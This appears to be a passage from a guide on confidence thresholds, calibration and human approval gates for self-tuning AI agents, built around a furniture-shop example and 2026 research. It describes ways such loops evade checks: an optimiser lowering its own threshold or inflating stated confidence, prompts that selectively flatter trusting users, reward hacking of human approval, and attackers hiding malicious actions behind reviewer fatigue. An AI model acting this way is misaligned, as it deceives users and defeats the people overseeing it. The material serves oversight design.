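A threshold of 0.85 or 0.9 usually applies to a single output, so it refers to a quality mark or a probability. In OpenAI's tutorial, the 0.85 was an average mark from four graders, so a summary that scores 0.85 does not have an 85% chance of being correct. A polite and complete reply to a customer could earn 0.9 from a judge and still give the wrong delivery date. Statistical confidence applies to a comparison between versions, and people more often set it at 95%, as ZayxShawn did with a 5% error limit.

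Software can get a probability from a model by asking for a number, asking the same question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appears, or reading the probabilities that the model computes for each possible answer. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried all three with GPT-4o as a judge, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39, 47 and 45 percentage points respectively. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's confidence can match its accuracy when measured by one method but not by another, so a threshold chosen for one method may not suit another.

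### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Suppose the shop's optimiser proposes 1,000 changes, a model estimates the probability that each one is an improvement, and the shop installs the 700 that score above 0.9 without human review. If the scores are calibrated, at most about 70 of the 700 are wrong. If only 80% of them are right, 140 are wrong.

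The usual measure of this fault is expected calibration error. It sorts cases into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

`error = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |average score − share right|`

If the 700 changes have an average score of 0.95 and 80% are right, their gap is 0.15. If the other 300 average 0.60 and 60% are right, their gap is zero. The calibration error is then 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105.

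A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which cases to check. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always reports a confidence of 0.35, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its successes from its failures.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system decides some cases and declines to decide the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who weighed the consequences of errors against those of declining to decide. Raising the confidence threshold should lower the error rate among the cases the system decides but increase the number it declines.

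Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured this with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability without giving reasons. These results, calculated from their figures, cover 4,850 cases with known labels:

| JEV decides alone if its confidence is | Cases it decides | Errors among them | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | 100% | 11.5% (556) | 0 |
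| At least 0.6 | 96% | 9.9% (460) | 214 |
| At least 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% (198) | 1,106 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% (51) | 2,518 |

In the shop, people would handle the cases passed on, but Li and colleagues simulated sending them to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive judge. With the threshold at 0.9, it got 75% of the 1,106 difficult cases right, leaving about 277 errors, although some of these were probably mistakes in the labels. Together, the two judges were right 90.2% of the time, compared with about 88.5% for JEV alone. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the reliability of the whole arrangement, including what happens after a case goes to a person.

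The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a bad change costs the shop $100 to fix, a review costs $10, and reviewers always catch a bad change. Skipping the review saves money only if the chance of a bad change is below 10%, so the threshold should be 0.9. If a bad change would cost $1,000 to fix, the threshold should be 0.99.

The right confidence threshold also depends on the task. Li and colleagues could stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a set of ordinary answer comparisons without handing off any cases. Checking facts against a source needed a threshold of 0.8, and a set of harder problems needed 0.99, which meant handing off 90% of cases. A threshold that works for delivery questions may therefore be far too low for warranty disputes.

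### Measurements of stated confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, released mostly in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. A single threshold would therefore tend to let through too many hard cases and hold back too many easy ones.

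ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newest, so a company that switches to a newer, cheaper model should not assume that its threshold will still work.

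*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to a gate that reviews proposed changes. Coding agents attempted 100 software tasks, then another agent using the same model read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
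| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In this review, 72% of the estimates for failed changes were 0.7 or higher. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut that share to 45%. Asking several models would not have helped much. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

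Newer judges do better when the answer can be checked. On the two sets of comparisons that Li and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 3.5% and 2.0% of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.9 confidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is less reliable on inputs unlike those used to measure or train it. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that separate models trained to estimate confidence did well on familiar tasks, but their gains did not consistently carry over to programming and factual questions outside their training. *CALIBER* (2026) improved confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions by training the model itself, but the estimates still deviated from actual accuracy.

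Li and colleagues got their worst results on free text without a reference answer. They asked three judges whether 200 general answers contained false claims, with no source to check against. The judges agreed with human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Many of the shop's replies are also free text without a reference answer. Raising the threshold would not help, because JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

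Style also affected JEV's accuracy. At a confidence of 0.9 or above, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. This is a particular problem for a self-tuning loop, because an optimiser that learns to add elaborate wording will move the assistant's replies towards the cases where the judge is wrong with high confidence.

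### Recalibration and conformal methods

Recalibration uses labelled cases to correct the scores. If the shop checks 200 changes with scores near 0.95 and finds that 80% are improvements, it can treat 0.95 as 0.80 from then on. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's scores with a fitted curve, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But a randomly chosen success had only a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure, and adjusting the scale cannot improve that. The corrected scores would nearly all be close to 35%, so almost none would pass a threshold of 0.9.

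A correction fitted to a few cases may not carry over to others, as happened with Wahi's tuned judge. Li and colleagues used a small sample to correct JEV's probabilities, which improved them on one task and made them worse on two. Choosing the threshold cautiously worked better. With about 100 labelled cases, picking the cheapest threshold whose measured loss was within two points left a 45% risk that the real loss would exceed two points. Requiring a 95% statistical bound on the loss to be within that limit cut the risk to about 5%.

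Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The shop could use it to label each proposed change "better" or "not better":

1. Collect 99 past changes whose correct label is known.
2. For each, record how surprising the correct label was, as 1 minus the probability the judge gave it.
3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the limit.
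4. For a new change, keep every label whose surprise is within the limit.

The resulting set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the set has one label, the system acts on it, and if the set has both, a person decides.

The 90% guarantee covers all the label sets, so the error rate among automatic decisions can exceed 10%. Suppose 600 of 1,000 changes get one label and are decided automatically, while 400 get both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so if 100 sets miss the correct label, all 100 are among the 600, and nearly 17% of automatic decisions are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method that limits this error rate directly.

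The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. It also holds only on average, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out, so the shop could get 95% coverage on delivery questions and 60% on refunds. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the questions stayed the same, but coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the model saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer.

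### Thresholds that go stale

A self-tuning loop breaks the exchangeability assumption because each update changes the system that produces the scores. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that each update depends on past data and determines what data comes next, so standard conformal guarantees do not directly apply.

Suppose the shop set its threshold at 0.9 in January, when 400 out of 1,000 changes scored above it and 95% of those were right. By June, the optimiser has learned to describe its changes in terms the judge scores highly. Now 700 out of 1,000 score above 0.9 and 80% of those are right, so the higher pass rate looks like an improvement even though the number of bad changes going live has risen from 20 to 140.

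Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured this effect in models that learned one task after another. In the most extreme case, conformal coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, but coverage depends on the probabilities themselves, which can shift a lot without changing the top answer. In one of their experiments, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in coverage, while changes in the scores' distribution explained 89%.

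The experiment involved updating the weights of models with at most 8 billion parameters. A new prompt also changes the probabilities a model computes, so a similar effect seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

Refitting the threshold after each update recovered most of the loss. On one sequence of tasks, the old threshold lost 33.1 points of coverage. A single new threshold for all tasks lost 5.6, and separate thresholds for each task, each fitted on 200 labelled cases, lost 1.8. If the shop handles five kinds of request, separate thresholds would need 1,000 labelled cases, rescored after every update. The shop can reuse the labels if they belong to fixed questions, but if people must judge each new output, nightly updates would soon overwhelm them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that labelled agent runs are scarce because each one can require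 model calls, tool use and human evaluation.

A smaller check can at least warn the shop of a problem. If reviewers see only the cases below the threshold, the shop never learns about confident mistakes, so it should also have them check a random sample of automatic decisions. In a sample of 50, about 47 would be right in January and about 40 in June. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often the outcome changes, for example from asking a person to answering directly. This needs no new labels, but a changed outcome may be an improvement, so the comparison only identifies cases to inspect.

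*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an older, known-safe version of a system to limit how far a new, untested version may depart from it.

### Thresholds the loop can edit

A loop that can edit its own threshold can easily raise its pass rate by lowering that threshold. If JEV's threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of cases decided automatically would rise from 77% to 96% without any change in its verdicts, and errors among those cases would rise from 198 to 460. If the shop measured quality by the share of conversations that close without a human clerk, an optimiser with access to the threshold would probably find this change quickly.

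Criterion drift has the same effect. A more lenient judge could raise the scores of hundreds of replies from 0.85 to 0.92 while the threshold setting stayed at 0.9.

Locking both files is not enough if the score comes from the assistant's stated confidence, because the assistant's prompt can change that number. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its estimates fell by an average of 0.12 for failed changes and 0.11 for successful ones, so the new wording lowered the estimates without making them more informative. An optimiser could raise them just as easily by adding "You are an expert who is rarely wrong."

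The threshold therefore belongs with the scoring and the test data, outside the files that the loop can edit. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that works this way. A model proposes edits to the agent's prompts and procedures, and a separate program called the kernel rejects any edit that alters the kernel's own files. The kernel grades the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of which is held out. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. Those limits apply to each step, so ten accepted edits could in principle raise the cost almost 58-fold.

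Even a gate that the loop cannot change has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the most general case, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other change. It also shows that, over a series of accepted updates, the limited score a gate is able to compute can rise in every round while the true score falls. Raising the threshold on that score would not reveal the decline.

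## Human approval gates

No automatic gate catches every bad change, so companies that sell self-tuning tools usually add an approval gate between the optimiser and the customers.

A person can judge a change without relying on the quality measure. The furniture shop's manager knows that giving credits to anyone who complains is a bad policy, even if the customers who get them leave five stars. The gate also makes someone accountable, because the shop can later ask who approved version 12 and what they knew. Finally, it slows the loop down. An optimiser that runs every night could install 365 versions a year, but if the manager approves at most one each Monday, customers use each version for at least a week, long enough for some complaints about late sofas to arrive.

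If the manager just approves whichever version scores higher, the approval gate delays the change without giving the shop a second opinion.

### What vendors leave to a person

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), a business using the service must approve every recommendation before it ships. The business can first run an A/B test on live traffic, however, so some of its customers may already be talking to the new version when a manager sees the results. For those customers, the decision to start the test matters more than the final approval.

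Microsoft's Agent Optimizer ranks the candidates. A developer then runs one command to copy the winner into the agent's local files and another to deploy it, according to *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (Microsoft, 2026). The published steps include no check that anyone has read the new prompt, and a company could presumably run both commands from a nightly script.

Google Cloud's *优化智能体提示* ("Optimise agent prompts") describes a web page that shows the system instructions before and after the change, with a button to accept it. On the command line, the developer types "y" to accept the change. According to *Optimize agents*, the documentation for Google's agent-building kit, the same command only prints the new instructions, and the developer decides what to do with them.

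ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, asks for approval earlier, before the administrator has seen any test result for the change. In its *Apply optimizations to agentic AI assets and reevaluate*, the administrator accepts the suggested fixes and then starts a new evaluation to find out whether they worked.

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, can save a winning prompt without human approval. In *Optimize an AI agent to sound human, judged by an AI detector*, Attensil (2026) turns on an "auto-commit" setting that adds the winner to the agent's list of versions, but treats it as a candidate and recommends a fuller evaluation before release.

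Anthropic lets developers choose between automatic updates and review for dreaming, its scheduled clean-up of agents' memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the software writes a reorganised copy of the memory and never changes the original. The developer then either attaches the copy to future sessions or deletes it. However, a failed or cancelled job leaves a partly written copy, which a script could attach by mistake.

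| Vendor | Can a change reach customers without a person's decision? |
|---|---|
| AWS | No, though an A/B test can come before the final decision |
| Microsoft | No, a developer applies and deploys it |
| Google | No, a developer accepts it |
| ServiceNow | No, an administrator accepts it, then tests it |
| LaunchDarkly | The software can save it automatically, but release is a separate decision |
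| Anthropic | Yes, if the developer chooses automatic memory updates |

Only one product here openly offers an automatic setting, and that setting changes memory, the part of the configuration that saved test questions cover least well.

Approval makes someone accountable only if the company keeps a record of it. While AWS's optimisation tools were in preview, AWS warned that CloudTrail, its audit log, did not record requests to them, and told customers not to use them for work that needs an audit log. AWS said it would add CloudTrail support and has since made the tools generally available, so the warning may be out of date. The shop would still need its own record of who approved each version and what evidence they had.

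### Scores and explanations on the approval screen

In Microsoft's printed example, the current version scores 0.60 and passes 71% of its tasks. The candidate scores 0.92 and passes all of them, and a star marks it as the best. The developer can also see the results for each task and the cost of running each version.

The overall score can hide a serious fault. For a customer-support agent, Microsoft's software generated six marking criteria with weights totalling 33, including 10 for policy compliance and 3 for safety boundaries. If the score is a weighted average, a version that got zero on safety and full marks on everything else would score 30/33, or 0.91, almost the same as the winner in the other example.

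The score may also come from the cases the optimiser used for tuning. In Google's kit, the validation cases are the training cases unless the developer supplies others. A developer who accepts the defaults sees a score partly inflated by overfitting, and the approval step doesn't correct for this.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automated systems, including the finding that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An approval screen that marks the winning prompt as soon as it opens therefore weakens the independent judgement that the gate should provide.

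AWS's *How it works* says that each new prompt comes with an explanation of what changed and why, and Microsoft's Prompt Optimizer gives reasons for every paragraph it alters. These explanations save time, but a model writes them, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong and can bias the reader. In Wahi's loops, a second model reviewed edits and approved six that lowered the pass rate.

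Reviewers can learn more from reading a few replies than from the score or the explanation. Attensil was tuning an email assistant to write less like an AI, with replies scored by a commercial detector. An early version of the code gave an empty reply the best possible score. A reviewer who saw only the score would have approved a change that made the assistant write nothing, though opening a single reply would have revealed the problem.

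### Reading an exploit in plain words

Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether optimised prompts openly describe reward hacking. They used GEPA in three settings where they had deliberately made the reward exploitable:

- **Exam questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one and answering correctly where there wasn't.
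- **Selective flattery.** Simulated users asked about false or doubtful ideas. Notes from past conversations showed whether each user tended to trust AI advice or check it, and the reward favoured agreeing with the trusting ones.
- **Word chains.** The model linked words into a chain, such as "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticised its own work. Admitting a flaw could lead the judge to reject a link, so confident praise paid better.

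For comparison, the researchers also trained models in the same settings with reinforcement learning. When the two kinds of system exploited the reward about equally often, the optimised prompts described the exploit more reliably than the trained models' written reasoning did. Most of the prompts that led to frequent reward hacking described the exploit.

One flattery prompt told the assistant to look through its notes on the user. The assistant was to debunk the idea if the user consulted doctors or lawyers, and to confirm it and mention supposed security reports if the user followed advice without checking. The models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they told the user, and very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust.

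Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the lines that described the exploit and keep the rest. Hacking fell, and the legitimate gains generally remained. The shop's manager could do the same by hand. If a new prompt included "promise a firm date to customers who have not questioned earlier answers", she could delete that line and keep a useful one about looking up orders.

However, nobody tested whether human reviewers would find the lines. The researchers also knew which exploit to look for because they had built it into the reward. A reviewer has to recognise exploits that nobody predicted, and some look harmless. In one of Wahi's loops, the exploit was an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble, which reads like a rule about house style.

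The tuned prompt also won't reveal a fault that the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any tuning, so the optimiser didn't need to add an instruction that caused this. The researchers had to reword the task before the experiment worked. If the shop's assistant already made overconfident promises, it could keep making them without any sign of the problem in its tuned prompt.

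Deleting the obvious lines didn't always remove the behaviour either. In a few cases the model doing the editing cut the main description of the exploit but left fragments that still encouraged it, though less than before. The manager would have to test the edited prompt again.

### What reading a prompt can't settle

Biddulph and Carroll's flattery prompt also contained a long list of rules about bold text, paragraph length and tone. They had to remove instructions that didn't contribute to the reward before the important ones stood out.

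A production prompt can be much longer. The 8,000-token Microsoft prompt that Jain and Chowdhary tuned would take about 25 minutes to read. A list of changes is quicker to check, but it doesn't show how a new sentence interacts with the old ones. It can also hide slow drift, so the manager should see the current prompt beside the original as well.

Even a short prompt can surprise a careful reader, as the tests of similar maths instructions on PaLM 2-L showed.

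Reading a prompt is better suited to checking what it tells the assistant to do. In an example from Google's documentation, an optimiser learned from three questions that a "bad" number is a prime and a "good" one is not. Its new instructions also forbade the assistant from saying that it can't answer such questions. A developer can decide in seconds whether that ban is acceptable, but only a test can show how often the assistant will now answer correctly. The shop would therefore use the paired tests to check accuracy and ask the manager about policy, such as whether the assistant should ever promise a date.

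Automatic shortening would make this easier, but a method that deletes every line without a measurable benefit would also delete "Confirm with the customer before issuing a refund", because that line doesn't raise the score. The shop should let the method remove only lines that the optimiser added.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

More approval requests can make a system less safe if they wear out the person who answers them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for coding agents that ask permission before risky actions.

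Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. By those labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. A program with fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action was

`max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))`

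where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula has no breaks in which the reviewer recovers.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
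|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No real reviewer took part. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that a human study would have to confirm it. The failure rates were also high partly because the set of actions was hard, with two thirds of them dangerous, and the scoring program was weak.

The same formula can be applied to the shop. Suppose that the optimisers for all its agents propose 100 changes in random order, ten of them bad, and C is 25. If the manager reviews all 100, she misses about 4.4 of the bad ones. If software sends her only the 40 it rates riskiest and these include eight of the ten, about 2.5 get through, counting the two she never sees. If the 40 include only six, about 4.4 get through, and if they are chosen at random, about 6.2 do. Sending her fewer requests therefore helps only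 if the software is good at picking out the bad changes.

An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% stayed effective until about 100 harmless actions, then weakened, and by 250 it was no better than the first policy.

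Turan also had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and the "cautious" one marked 45. If real managers differ to a similar degree, the shop's policy could depend on who is on duty.

### Signs that scrutiny is fading

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research on real people, most of it about tasks other than approving prompt changes. They cite reports of "approval fatigue" among people who supervise coding agents. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code that passed its tests was correct. A manager who approves any prompt that passes the 50 saved questions takes the same shortcut.

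They also argue that oversight weakens the skills it depends on, an idea that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". A manager who used to write the assistant's prompt knows why each sentence is there, but after two years of clicking "accept" she may forget, and the rare change that needs her judgement will be the hardest for her to assess.

A company can look for several warning signs:

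- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the changes are more complicated.
- The reviewer disagrees with the system less and less often.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

A falling rejection rate may mean that the manager is checking less carefully or that the proposals have improved. To help tell which, the shop could occasionally plant a change that is obviously wrong, such as one that lets the assistant read out another customer's address, and see whether she rejects it. This is similar to Wahi's canary cases, except that it tests the manager rather than the agent. The software must refuse to install the planted change even if she approves it.

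Estimating how often a reviewer misses bad changes takes many planted errors. A reviewer who misses 30% of bad changes still has a 17% chance of catching five out of five, and a 3% chance of catching ten out of ten. If one request in 20 contains a planted error, it takes 200 requests to test a reviewer on ten of them, or more than six months at one request a night. A team with few changes would need to plant errors more often, which would use up some of the reviewer attention that the planted errors are meant to protect.

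Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which a company might later use to judge staff performance. Reviewers may also learn to meet the measure, for instance by leaving a request open for five minutes before clicking.

Approval can also become a flawed measure of quality. If the optimiser learns from which changes the manager accepted, it will be rewarded for anything that helps get a change accepted, including a confident summary or a short, soothing explanation. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as reward hacking of human oversight. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping approvals out of the optimiser's data, or by regularly having someone else recheck a sample of approved changes.

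### Fewer and better-prepared requests

Running the statistical test before human review is the easiest way to reduce the reviewer's workload. In the PACE experiment, a manager placed after one of the statistical gates would have had almost nothing to review.

The shop can also sort changes by the damage they could do. A fixed rule that a person reviews any edit to refunds, identity checks or tools that spend money would be safer than relying on confidence scores, because models are often confident about bad changes. Since a sentence about deliveries can change how the assistant handles refunds, software should also run the old and new prompts on saved refund questions and flag the change for review if any outcome differs.

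With batching, the optimiser finishes a group of related edits and presents them together. The manager would then see the three edits that widened the credits policy on one screen, where their combined effect is much easier to spot. A bad edit could be approved along with six good ones, so she needs to be able to reject one and have the rest tested again.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation. In the shop, a request might go like this:

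1. The manager sees the changed sentences, beside both the current prompt and the original.
2. She reads the saved conversations whose outcome changed, starting with those that got worse.
3. She writes down whether she would accept the change, and why.
4. The software shows her the scores, including those on held-out questions.
5. She makes a final decision, and the software stores it with the version number.

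This takes longer than clicking a button, and early evidence suggests people may dislike tools designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The extra effort is worthwhile for one well-chosen change a week, but probably not for thirty a day.

Some remedies change the reviewer's job rather than the screen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. The reviewer also should not benefit from approval. If the manager's bonus depends on how many conversations close without a clerk, another person should decide on changes that affect that number.

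One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it works. This distinction applies more to agents that ask permission every minute than to a weekly prompt review, where the manager has time to think. None of the research they cite measures how well people review prompt changes over months, so it is hard to say how quickly her judgement would decline.

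### Approval in advance

A person can also approve a plan that sets limits and tests for future changes, instead of approving each change separately. Regulators already do this for medical devices.

In the United States, a 2022 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (section 515C) lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In its guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. For software that detects blocked arteries, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new type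 of scanner if the software passes a set test. That test must compare each new version with a fixed reference to prevent the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a change that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment is not a "substantial modification" and does not require a new assessment. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Metaview's ranking of applicants carries a similar risk, and recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

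The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or reverse those outputs. They complain that such frameworks provide little guidance on whether a person can realistically do this at each decision. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a recent amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

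It is not obvious that a loop with fixed weights "continues to learn" in the Act's sense when it rewrites a prompt. A furniture shop's support assistant would probably not be high-risk in any case, but the shop could still write a plan of its own:

- The optimiser may change the wording about deliveries and assembly, but nothing about refunds, credits or identity checks.
- Each candidate must pass a paired test on recent conversations and score no more than two points below the frozen original.
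- Software restores the previous version if complaints rise above a set rate.
- The plan expires after three months or ten changes, and the manager then reviews the whole prompt.

The manager would make one careful decision instead of dozens of hurried ones, but any mistake in the plan would apply to every change made under it. If she forgot to list credits as a forbidden subject, the optimiser could widen them ten times before anyone checked again.
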